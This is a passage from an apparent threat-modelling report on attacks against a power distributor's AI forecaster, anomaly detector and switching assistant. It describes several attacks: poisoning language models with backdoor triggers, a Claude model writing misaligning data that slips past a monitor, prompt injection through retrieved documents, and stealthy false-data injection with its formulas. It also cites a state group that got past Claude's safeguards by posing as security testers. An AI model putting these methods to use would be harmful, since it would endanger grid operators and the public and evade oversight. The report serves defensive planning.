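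One person could write 250 documents cheaply, so control and precision are bigger obstacles than money. An outsider can't make sure that a developer collects the documents or that they survive filtering, and Banerjee and Aarne call the approach "spray and pray". Souly and colleagues tested behaviours such as producing gibberish, switching from English to German and complying with harmful requests, which are much simpler than recommending one unsafe switching step at one substation. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives the safety training that commercial developers add afterwards, and further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

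#### A vendor's private data

Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually takes an insider or a break-in. But some companies also train on users' ratings, which outsiders can supply. An attacker who gets inside can study the company's filters and write examples that pass them.

Two recent experiments suggest that such screening can miss harmful data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues instructed an 8-billion-parameter model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on the lists, which contained no German words, and the copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users. This copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

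Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model has little reason to connect the hidden behaviour with the name. Ordinary lists without the name give the model the contrast it needs. The effect also appeared in another test, of harmful behaviour, where adding clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers (ones that conflict with the developers' intentions) from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present.

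This seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data makes little difference. But their fine-tuning sets always contained equal numbers of harmful requests with and without the trigger, so the contrast between them may have been there from the start.

A vendor that tests each batch of data separately could approve a batch that becomes harmful only in the final mixture. The attacker might not have to supply the clean examples, because the vendor may add similar ones during its normal work. However, Clarke and colleagues used small models, and the clean data had to closely resemble the poisoned data, since unrelated examples alone did not produce the effect.

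In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still make a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, but it was able to test its data against the monitor. An outside attacker would have to steal the monitor or build a good imitation, which is probably work for OC3 or OC4.

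#### The distributor's own data

To poison the load forecaster, an attacker has to alter the distributor's stored meter readings or its weather feed. A single professional with a stolen database password might manage this, so the lowest class capable of it is about OC2. The false forecasts could lead the distributor to schedule maintenance for a day of high demand, or to arrange its network in a way that overloads a line. Staff would notice large errors the next day when they compared the forecast with actual demand, and small errors would do little harm. A backdoor could stay hidden for longer because, as Thapa and colleagues point out, a model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

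The anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like, so it may treat an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already active on the control network during training. The intruder does not need to know anything about machine learning, only how to get into the network and stay there, which Volt Typhoon has shown the patience to do.

### Model files and updates

An attacker who can replace a trained model's file does not need to tamper with the training data. In what Banerjee and Aarne call a model swap, the attacker trains a corrupted version elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. They consider this more worrying than direct edits to a model's parameters, because crude edits tend to cause a sudden loss of accuracy that developers can notice by comparing the model with saved copies. A swapped model can perform normally until its trigger appears.

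The corrupted version may take few resources to make. If the assistant's vendor built its product on an openly published language model, anyone can download that model and fine-tune it. If the vendor uses a closed model, the attacker has to steal it first or train a substitute that behaves like it. The load forecaster is much smaller, so an attacker with a copy of the meter data could probably train a convincing replacement on an ordinary computer.

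Getting the file into place is harder. The forecaster runs on the distributor's own servers, so a group that has already entered the site's control systems could swap the file, which is roughly OC3 work. The assistant's updates come from its vendor, so an attacker would have to slip the false version into the vendor's release process unnoticed. Sandworm spread NotPetya by this kind of route. An OC3 group might manage this against a carelessly run vendor, but compromising a well-run one would probably take an OC4 group.

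A single professional could also try a version of this attack by publishing a corrupted model and waiting for someone to download it. Thapa and colleagues include such models among the risks to infrastructure. The attacker can't choose the victim, so this method suits someone who doesn't mind which utility they reach.

The most dangerous swap for the distributor may be in the anomaly detector. A corrupted detector could ignore one intruder's traffic and report everything else correctly, so staff would have no reason to doubt it.

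### Documents the assistant retrieves

The switching assistant looks up manuals, network records and vendor notices each time it drafts a plan. Someone who changes one of these documents may change the plan without touching the model. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant treats them as commands and lowers the priority of a serious alert, so no human analyst deals with it. The attacker has not stolen a password or broken into a server. The paper is conceptual, so it does not measure how often this would work.

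The access required depends on what the assistant reads. If it reads incoming emails or contractors' tickets, an OC1 attacker could reach it from outside by sending one. If it reads only internal manuals and records, the attacker needs an account that can edit them and must be at about OC2 or higher. The forecaster and the detector don't read documents, so this route affects only the assistant.

A harmful switching plan has to get past both the grid-analysis program and the engineer. So besides access, the attacker needs to know what the program checks, which steps look routine, and what the network will look like on the day of the switching. That requires the distributor's diagrams and somebody who understands switching. It would be easier if the attacker could also edit the network records that the program reads.

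#### How a small change could reach the control room

In Thapa and colleagues' scenario, a transmission grid operator's assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible action. The assistant draws on manuals, incident tickets, notes about the grid's layout and vendor advisories, and the attacker compromises just one of these sources. The scenario also covers what could happen after an operator accepts the recommendation.

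The operator's action could put more strain on neighbouring systems even if it doesn't damage anything directly. It could do this by changing protection settings, which determine when equipment disconnects itself, or the assumptions used to decide which power stations run. Other software may then reuse the same wrong information, so engineers who compare tools could find that the tools agree. The vendor and the operator may not know which of them is responsible for finding the fault.

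This example is an illustration, and the review records no such incident. The first half is easier to believe, because tampering with a document is simple and people under time pressure do accept plausible advice. There is much less research on the second half, the spread from one system to another. Of the 226 sources Thapa and colleagues kept for their review, only 23 dealt with it, while 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders.

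### Live sensor readings

Operators can't measure everything they need to know about a grid, so control-centre software calculates the grid's condition from meter readings, a process called state estimation. The readings overlap, so a faulty meter's reading usually conflicts with the value implied by the others. The software combines these discrepancies into one number, the size of the residual, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold.

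Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows the grid well enough can change the result without changing the residual. They used a simplified description of power flow, the DC model, in which

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the unknown state of the grid, and e is measurement error. H is a matrix, or table of numbers, that depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, using weights W that are larger for more accurate meters.

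Now suppose that an attacker wants the estimate to be wrong by an amount c, and adds a = Hc to the readings:

New estimate: (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

New residual: (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate is now wrong by exactly c, but the residual is unchanged, so the false readings pass the check if the true ones would have.

For example, two equally accurate meters might measure the same flow and both read 100. If an attacker changes one reading to 120, the software estimates 110, which differs from each reading by 10. If the attacker changes both to 120, the software estimates 120 and finds no disagreement. In a real grid, the overlapping readings come from many places, and the attacker can use H to work out which ones to change together and by how much.

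Liu and colleagues simulated false data injection attacks on standard test grids. The longer journal version, *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), added further results.

| What the attacker wants | Test grid | Meters to alter |
|---|---|---|
| Any hidden error | Each of five grids, from 9 to 300 buses (junctions) | 4 |
| One chosen error in one part of the state | 300 buses, 1,122 meters | About 10 in most cases |
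| Ten chosen errors, with everything else unchanged | 300 buses, 1,122 meters | 55 to 140 |
| A reasonable chance of success with a random set of meters | Various | 30% to 70% of all meters |

An attacker who can choose which meters to compromise therefore needs surprisingly few. But the attacker has to know H and alter the readings, either at the meters or on the way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that a grid's configuration is generally hard to obtain. In 2011 they concluded that practical constraints strictly limit these attacks and that the attacks posed no immediate threat to power grids.

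#### Where the check gets its strength

These studies concern transmission grids, and the example distributor may be worse protected. *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proved that in the DC model, with one flow reading per line, the residual check depends entirely on the grid's closed loops. Flows around a loop have to be consistent with one another, so each independent loop gives the software one test. The number of tests is the number of lines minus the number of buses, plus one, so a test grid with 186 lines and 118 buses gives 69 tests.

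Many local distribution networks run as trees, with no closed loops. For a tree the formula gives zero, so any set of line readings would pass and the attacker would not need H. Customers' meters and substation totals give the distributor other comparisons, but it can't assume that a check designed for looped grids will protect it.

The load forecaster would use false readings to predict the next day's demand. The assistant's plans could pass an analysis based on the wrong flows. The anomaly detector looks for unusual traffic, so it might miss a false number in an otherwise normal message.

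### Does the attacker have to know everything?

Research on these attacks often assumes the attacker knows more than a real one would. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a review of the field, reported that most work on false data injection assumed complete knowledge of the grid's layout and line properties. *Topology Learning Aided False Data Injection Attack without Prior Topology Information* (2021) calls full knowledge of the layout unlikely in practice. Thapa and colleagues similarly criticize AI security research for often assuming that the model can be inspected and that testing happens offline. Infrastructure operators mostly run closed products that they can't stop for a test. If this criticism is right, an operator that takes the research literally could spend its budget defending against an attacker that doesn't exist.

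The main reply is that a state can steal the information it lacks. The theft of PLC project files in 2026 supports this, at least for industrial equipment. The example distributor has made such theft easier by keeping a map of its grid on the business network, where a criminal might well reach it too.

Attackers can also infer some of the information they can't steal. Someone who can query a model many times may be able to train a copy of it and look for weaknesses in the copy. For power grids, *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) describes "blind" attacks, in which the attacker uses meter readings to reconstruct an equivalent of H, the matrix that relates those readings to the state of the grid. Early versions required no knowledge of the grid's layout, but they did require access to every meter in the part of the grid under attack.

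Li and colleagues improved on this using only 186 snapshots of past readings from every line of the 118-bus grid, with no other information about the system. The structure they recovered behind the residual check overlapped with the true one by more than 99% when measurement noise was below about 6%, and by about 91% when noise reached 10%. Four older methods achieved 84.5% to 87.3% at 10% noise. These results are for the DC model. For the more accurate AC model, which also covers voltages and reactive power, their attack still needed the grid's layout. It is an open question whether any attack on the AC model can work without it.

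Stolen knowledge also goes out of date. H changes whenever operators open or close a line, so false readings based on last year's diagram may be inconsistent with one another. The attacker needs current switch positions, which requires keeping access to the grid operator's systems or having a source there.

The critics are therefore right about most attackers, but not about an OC4 group that has spent a year in the network. Patience matters more here than mathematical skill, because an intruder who stays long enough can collect both the diagrams and the readings. An operator planning for such a group should assume that the group knows the grid, and should not rely on keeping its diagrams secret.

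### The vendor

An attacker inside the assistant's vendor could reach the assistant's fine-tuning data, its updates and perhaps the records customers send. Even an OC2 attacker with a stolen password may be able to enter a small vendor's office network. Changing the product unnoticed is harder because the attacker has to understand how the vendor builds, tests and releases it. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how likely attacks through suppliers are to succeed, so any estimate here is rough.

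The value of an attack on an AI vendor depends on how many customers the vendor has. A year-long operation against a well-defended vendor would not be worth the effort for someone who wanted to disrupt one distributor, but it would be for a government that wanted the option of disrupting 50 utilities in a crisis. Tools for listing an AI product's dependencies are still immature, according to Thapa and colleagues, so an operator may not know which suppliers it shares with its neighbours.

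Access to a supplier can also make a cheap attack reliable. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers break into an AI company and learn how its data filters work. They then flood public code repositories with material that passes the filters, and the company's next coding model writes subtle flaws into American software. Anyone can publish poisoned material, but a state could also pay for the break-in, which removes much of the guesswork about whether the material will get through.

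### Insiders

An insider may not need a technical attack. One of the distributor's OT engineers could change the anomaly detector's thresholds so that it reported nothing. A member of the data team could retrain the forecaster on altered readings, and someone who maintains the manuals could change what the assistant retrieves. Each already has the access and knowledge that an outsider would need months to acquire. RAND puts insiders in OC3, although a disgruntled employee acting alone might spend no money.

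States can recruit or coerce insiders, and they can wait for a recruit to move into a useful job. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers to tamper with AI systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely to do so, because the threat of prosecution deters some. They leave criminal groups off their list of main threats because they think tampering pays less than ransomware or data theft.

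That last judgement is about the developers of the most advanced models and may not hold for a utility. A ransomware gang that could blind the distributor's detector for a weekend would have more time to spread through the network before anyone responded. The tampering would earn the gang nothing by itself but would make the extortion more likely to succeed.

### What is cheap and what still takes a state

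The table separates a crude version of each attack from one that is hidden and aimed at a particular result. For each version, it gives the lowest class of attacker that could plausibly carry it out without help from AI.

| Route | Crude version | Hidden and targeted version |
|---|---|---|
| Public training text | OC1: publish documents and hope that a developer uses them | OC4: learn the developer's filters and plant a specific behaviour that survives later training; no experiment here has shown this |
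| Private training data | OC2: alter the forecaster's stored readings | OC3 with an insider, otherwise OC4: get a backdoor past a vendor's screening |
| Model files and updates | OC2: publish a corrupted model for anyone to download | OC3 for a file on the distributor's own servers; OC4 for a well-run vendor's update |
| Retrieved documents | OC1: send a misleading document to an assistant that reads outside material | OC3 with grid expertise: get a dangerous plan past the analysis program and the engineer |
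| Live sensor readings | OC2: change readings that nobody cross-checks | OC3 with an insider, otherwise OC4: keep false readings consistent across a looped grid |
| Vendor | OC2: steal customers' records from a small supplier | OC4: tamper with a release that many utilities install |
| Insider | OC3 by RAND's definition, at almost no cost: change a threshold | OC4: recruit someone and direct them for years |

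An attacker without state support could attempt some version of every route. So even an operator that plans only for criminals and amateurs has to consider misleading documents, altered readings and staff who misuse their access. These attacks would mostly cause confusion, bad forecasts or missed alerts, and the attacker would have little control over the outcome.

A state's resources matter most when the attacker needs to cause a particular physical effect at a chosen time, stay hidden until then, or reach many operators through one supplier. OC4 would usually be enough for these attacks. OC5 matters mainly if the attacker has to get into a leading AI developer that has already prepared for OC4. The distributor can't do much about that developer's security, but it controls what its assistant reads, who can change its meter data and whether a corrupted plan can reach a switch.

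## Has AI given weaker attackers the capabilities of a state?

RAND's classes tie an attacker's capability to the kind of organisation behind an operation. An OC4 operation has 100 specialists because a large institution can employ them. If a model can do some of those specialists' work, a criminal group might approach OC4 capability without hiring anyone. The estimates in the previous section assumed no help from AI, so some of them may understate the threat.

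Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's Cyber Division, believes that many criminal groups now have "nation-state-type capabilities", mainly because AI lets mid-tier groups work on a much larger scale (DiMolfetta, *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation-state hackers*). But state attackers have other advantages, including skilled staff, zero-days, engineers who understand industrial plants, patience, and people who can recruit an insider or enter a building. AI helps with some of these far more than with others.

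### Technical skill

In August 2026 the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, that unidentified attackers were using AI-written scripts against Siemens PLCs in American factories, energy companies, water utilities and other sites. The attackers looked for controllers exposed to the internet, then had AI write scripts based on public information about known flaws. The scripts used a free software library to read and change a controller's memory and program, and they looked like ordinary monitoring tools. The targeted models included safety controllers.

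The agencies wrote that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. But they did not identify the attackers, who might be skilled government programmers using AI to save time, so the case doesn't show that unskilled people can now do this. The controllers were also easy targets, with outdated software or weak logins. CyberAv3ngers got into similar equipment in 2023 without any known help from AI. But they mostly needed only a default password, and the new scripts can do more once inside.

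The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides better evidence of what a model can do by itself. It tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers its newest range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company's network. The designers reviewed its security as a real company might and did not plant a way in, so a model had to find one. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the range.

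GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts without human help. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. For comparison, RAND defines an amateur attacker (OC1) as having several days and up to $1,000.

AISI had tested weaker models on other ranges in spring 2026. The GPT-5.5 results in this table come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Claude Mythos results come from Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which marks them as unconfirmed.

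| Range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a corporate network | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | The same | Claude Mythos | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An attack on an industrial control system | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | The same | Claude Mythos | About 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

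Unlike a real company's network, Zero Energy had no security team watching it, which gave the model an important advantage. Thesis9 also reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop customers from using the model for attacks, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not expect the same result.

Those safeguards may only delay weaker attackers. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability by about the middle of 2027.

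The model in Zero Energy completed every run without human help, but some investigators still doubt that AI can replace a skilled attacker. After a campaign in which someone used AI to break into FortiGate firewalls, the incident response company Arete concluded that AI improves efficiency but does not replace technical skill. That may have been true of that attacker and those tools, but it is hard to apply to Zero Energy.

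### Zero-days

Finding zero-days used to depend on scarce experts, and AI can now do some of their work. AISI uses short tasks to test models on skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws. On the expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4, according to Digital Watch.

Tests like these do not show how many zero-days attackers have gained. Attackers may be using AI to find flaws they keep secret. Defenders are searching with AI too, and each flaw they fix may be one a state was saving. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, so they can't say whether AI has narrowed the gap in zero-days between criminals and states.

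In OT, a published flaw can be nearly as useful to an attacker as a zero-day, because operators are slow to install fixes. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security testing company Frenos, argues that AI has shortened the time between the publication of a flaw and a working script to exploit it, even for people who could not have written the script themselves. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026). Proctor has a commercial interest in this claim, but it fits the Siemens campaign, in which the attackers relied on known flaws and poor configuration.

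CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI attacks more broadly, finding that automated attack tools have not changed attackers' techniques or the flaws they target. AI has therefore given weaker attackers little of the capability that depends on a state's stock of zero-days, but they can already do plenty of damage with flaws that operators have not fixed.

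### Scale

An agentic framework lets a small team attack many organisations at once, which used to take many people. The user gives the framework a goal, and a language model divides it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose the next step.

The best-known framework is ARTEX, which its developer released free in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August. In November, the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. Energy companies were among the targets. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access, such as an administrator's, less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

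The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to spread. ARTEX works with many language models, including closed American ones, but attackers mostly used cheap models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI noted that these models had no observable guardrails when a user described the work as security testing.

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning to other frameworks. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reported campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a presidential order directed the change of term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), people chose the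 targets and supervised the work in the campaigns documented so far, so the attacks were not fully autonomous.

Criminals have clearly benefited. The FBI describes attacks for profit on South Korean financial institutions in which the attackers used ARTEX and stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people. But the largest published campaigns are linked to China:

- Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on the software company ConnectWise and its customers. The group took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications use to sign in, and used them to reach customers' systems. The Hacker News reports that the group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts on cloud services. The FBI's November notice describes the same accounts as ones the attackers were able to access, so the number of successful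 break-ins is unclear.
- The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to Vapor Panda, a group based in China. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

The group got malware into nine of 200 organisations, a success rate below 5%, so it achieved less than the number of targets suggests. A low rate may still satisfy an attacker who spends almost nothing on each attempt. Operators should expect many more attempts from all kinds of attackers. Jason Bilnoski, an FBI official, told CyberScoop that he saw an exponential increase in AI use by both states and criminals.

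#### The campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

A state-sponsored group was using AI this way before ARTEX existed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary of the report, the attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security company doing defensive tests, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation by itself.

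The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's later comparison of the campaign with others is more useful to a planner. Anthropic found that GTG-1002 used about as many techniques as attackers it considered a medium risk. The campaign stood out because the attackers had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another.

Building that software still took some skill in November 2025, but eight months later anyone could download ARTEX. This is the clearest public example of an attack method passing from a state-sponsored group to everyone else, although nothing suggests that ARTEX's developer copied GTG-1002.

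### Knowledge of industrial processes

An attacker who can write to a controller's memory may not know how that will affect the pump or breaker it controls. In the Siemens campaign, the attackers were reading from controllers to learn about the surrounding equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA judged that they were probably preparing for later disruption. Proctor called this "the first half of an effects operation" and expected the second half to require few resources.

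He may be right about crude disruption. Someone who doesn't care what breaks can change values until something stops working. Causing a particular result at a chosen time takes much more knowledge, and published manuals contain only some of it. They cover how a type of controller works, but not which valve matters at a certain plant or how its operators would respond.

A language model could still help an attacker who has stolen that information. It can explain a controller's program to someone who cannot read one, a job that used to require hiring an engineer. This makes the 2026 theft of PLC project files more worrying. No attacker is publicly known to have used AI this way, but explaining a controller's program is a small step from writing scripts for it.

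The Cooling Tower results are the most direct evidence on industrial attacks. If Claude Mythos did complete about three of ten runs, a model can sometimes carry out a simulated industrial attack from start to finish without a human engineer. Failure in a simulation has no consequences for the attacker, but in a real plant it can expose the whole operation, as it did with Triton. An attacker who needs to succeed on the first attempt can't rely on a method that works about three times in ten.

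Zero Energy doesn't fill this gap, because it simulates a company's office network. A model that can take over such a network might reach the computers that engineers use to program controllers, but it would still need the skills to use them in an attack.

### Patience and staying hidden

States have kept access to American utilities for at least five years without using it. AI could make this cheaper, since a program can check on a stolen account every week and no one has to be paid to do it. The AI attacks reported so far, however, have been fast and easy to notice. The FBI found that ARTEX produces large amounts of traffic that may set off alarms, although the speed of the attack leaves defenders little time to react. In at least one intrusion, security software blocked ARTEX's attempts to reach the servers that control a company's user accounts.

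The scripts in the Siemens campaign were harder to detect because they imitated monitoring tools, a disguise that would help any attacker stay in a system longer. But the agencies did not say how long the attackers had been active in any one system, and unless the attackers are identified, nobody can say whether AI made a weaker attacker more patient.

An attacker who can gain administrator access in three hours may not need to spend months in an office network. The attackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine prepared for months, and might have needed less time with AI.

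But criminals still need income, so easier access gives them no reason to leave it unused for years. State attackers are hard to plan for because they stay in systems silently for a long time, and that depends more on their purpose than on their tools.

### People and physical access

AI does not directly supply the spies, burglars or legal cover that an OC4 operation can call on. A model may write a convincing email to an engineer, but it cannot meet a disgruntled engineer in person, enter a substation or protect a hacker from arrest.

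AI can find attack routes that don't require physical access. The FBI warned that agentic frameworks can map the connections between organisations and use a weak supplier to reach a better-defended customer. Many operators have already given suppliers access that could be used this way.

An attacker with an agentic framework could probably find the vendor of the example distributor's switching assistant and test the vendor's systems for weaknesses in an afternoon. If the vendor has left a connection open to the distributor's records, the attacker doesn't need an insider. But attackers still can't reach a controller with no network connection unless they get a person or an infected device into the building. States are much better at that than other attackers, and no published evidence suggests that AI has changed this.

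### Estimating how much AI helps each kind of attacker

In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI tried to put numbers on this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. The scenarios use RAND's classes and include OC4 sabotage of small and large utilities. Each model estimates the expected economic damage in a year by multiplying four factors:

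expected damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

A modest change in several factors can produce a large change in the result. Suppose that ten groups each attack utilities five times a year, succeed 2% of the time, and cause $2 million of damage with each success:

10 × 5 × 0.02 × $2 million = $2 million

Now suppose AI increases the number of groups to 15, their attempts to ten a year and their chance of success to 3%. The damage per attack stays the same:

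15 × 10 × 0.03 × $2 million = $9 million

In this invented example, the expected damage is 4.5 times as high, although no factor has more than doubled. The risk can therefore rise sharply even if a group doesn't become as capable as a state.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the four factors for attackers who used little or no AI, relying on past cases and threat reports. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the factors. They linked these estimates to a model's scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, so they could update the results as models improved.

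AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was much larger for a hypothetical model that could reliably complete every task in both tests. But AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. No single factor explained most of the increase. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more harmful.

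This is weak evidence against the idea that AI simply raises all attackers to the same level. Nine human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, and revised their figures after discussing their disagreements. Language models playing the part of experts estimated the effect in the other scenarios, and one person checked their answers for implausible values. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the models' estimates of the chance of success were similar to the humans', but their estimates of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attempts were often lower. The models' estimates were also more confident, especially for more capable AI.

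The AI in the study by Murray and colleagues also dates from 2025. Models in use a year later are far better at hacking, and attackers can download software to run them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The structure of their analysis is more useful than its results, because a utility can use it to ask separately whether AI brings more attackers, more attempts, more success or more damage.

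Expected annual damage is also a poor measure of pre-positioning. A state could hold access for five years without causing any damage, then use it in a war and cause more than all the criminal attacks of those years combined. That decision would depend on politics, which a test of hacking ability cannot predict.

### Should planners stop distinguishing attackers by type?

One answer is that an operator should assume the same capability whoever the attacker is, mainly because PLCs stay in use for so long. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks a model can finish alone has been doubling every few months. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, criminals will have any technical skill that AI now gives a state long before a utility replaces its PLCs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by telling organisations to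 reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The other answer is that states keep advantages that AI does not supply, such as patience, spies and legal cover. States also use AI. A team of 100 specialists with AI agents can do more than before, so a criminal group may improve a great deal and still be as far behind. For example, Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that both criminals and states use ARTEX.

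These two answers conflict less than they seem to, because an operator has to defend against what an attacker can actually do, however far that attacker is behind others. If a criminal with AI can now get into a utility's network, the utility needs better protection, even if states have improved just as much. But a planner can't assume that an attacker with strong technical skills also has a state's other resources, so whether a weaker attacker can match a state depends on what each attack requires.

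This table revises some of the earlier estimates for the example distributor. The revised estimates are still judgements, and they assume the attacker can use a model about as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards.

| Attack | Lowest class without AI | Lowest class with AI | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the load forecaster's file on the distributor's servers | OC3 | Probably OC2 | Staff or software that notice a noisy intruder |
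| Get a dangerous switching plan past the checks | OC3 with grid expertise | OC3, perhaps without a human grid expert | Current diagrams and switch positions |
| Keep false readings consistent across a looped grid | OC3 with an insider, otherwise OC4 | The same | Long, hidden access to many meters |
| Tamper with a well-run vendor's update | OC4 | OC3 if nobody is monitoring closely, otherwise OC4 | The vendor's own checks before release |
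| Recruit an insider and direct them for years | OC4 | The same | People, time and legal cover |

AI lowers the estimates most where an attack depends on breaking into an ordinary network, and does not change them where it depends on waiting or on people. RAND's class definitions don't capture some of this change, because an attacker can stay within the OC2 figures for people, time and money and still do much more than RAND expected of that class in 2024. For example, at the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about 200 attempts on a network like Zero Energy.

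## How does a planner decide which attacker to assume?

AI has made an attacker's type a less reliable guide to its capability, but the distributor still has to write an adversary model. Planners have three methods for choosing which attacker to assume. In threat-based planning, they list likely attackers and prepare for the strongest plausible one. In consequence-based planning, they start from the worst outcome and work back to whatever could cause it. In strategic planning, they assume that the attacker will see the defences and then choose a target.

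### Threat-based planning

The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) publishes a guide for governments that have to write a design basis threat for nuclear sites. An electricity distributor could follow much the same steps:

1. Collect information about potential adversaries from intelligence agencies, police, incident reports and attacks on similar infrastructure.
2. Remove any adversary who could not cause an unacceptable outcome. Ignore existing defences when judging this, because somebody may later remove a defence that the plan does not seem to need.
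3. Remove any adversary who has neither the motive nor the intention to attack, and write down why.
4. Group the rest into types, and give each type a set of attributes that could realistically occur together.
5. Adjust the result for cost and uncertainty, and fit it to the particular site.

At step 3, the IAEA advises caution about ruling out a highly capable adversary only because it seems to lack a motive. Step 4 prevents the opposite mistake of assuming an attacker who probably doesn't exist, such as one with an employee's access, a government's budget and an activist's indifference to arrest.

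Several types of attacker usually remain after these steps. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, describes a German guideline that turns them into a single IEC security level (SL). Assessors score each attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4, look up the level for that combination, and keep the highest level that any attacker reaches. Resources count for more than know-how, because an attacker with money can hire experts. An attacker who scores 4 for resources and 2 for know-how gets SL 4, while one with the reverse scores gets SL 3. The method can also assign a level to the disgruntled control engineer, who fits no row of the IEC's own table.

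The guideline then lets assessors subtract one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, could be traced, or could do little harm to safety. Subtracting a level for traceability makes sense for an employee who fears prison, but less sense for intelligence officers whose government protects them.

The example distributor's list might include an angry employee, a ransomware gang, a group that tries default passwords and, strongest of these, a foreign intelligence service running an OC4 operation. An OC5 operation would be stronger still, but the planner might find it implausible that a state would give one distributor top priority. The choice of attacker depends heavily on that judgement, which new information can overturn. The IAEA acknowledges that defences designed only for known threats may fail against future ones. It suggests that governments consider assuming a stronger attacker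 for new facilities, since upgrades cost more once a facility is running. The same reasoning applies to a controller that will stay in a substation for 15 years.

### Consequence-based planning

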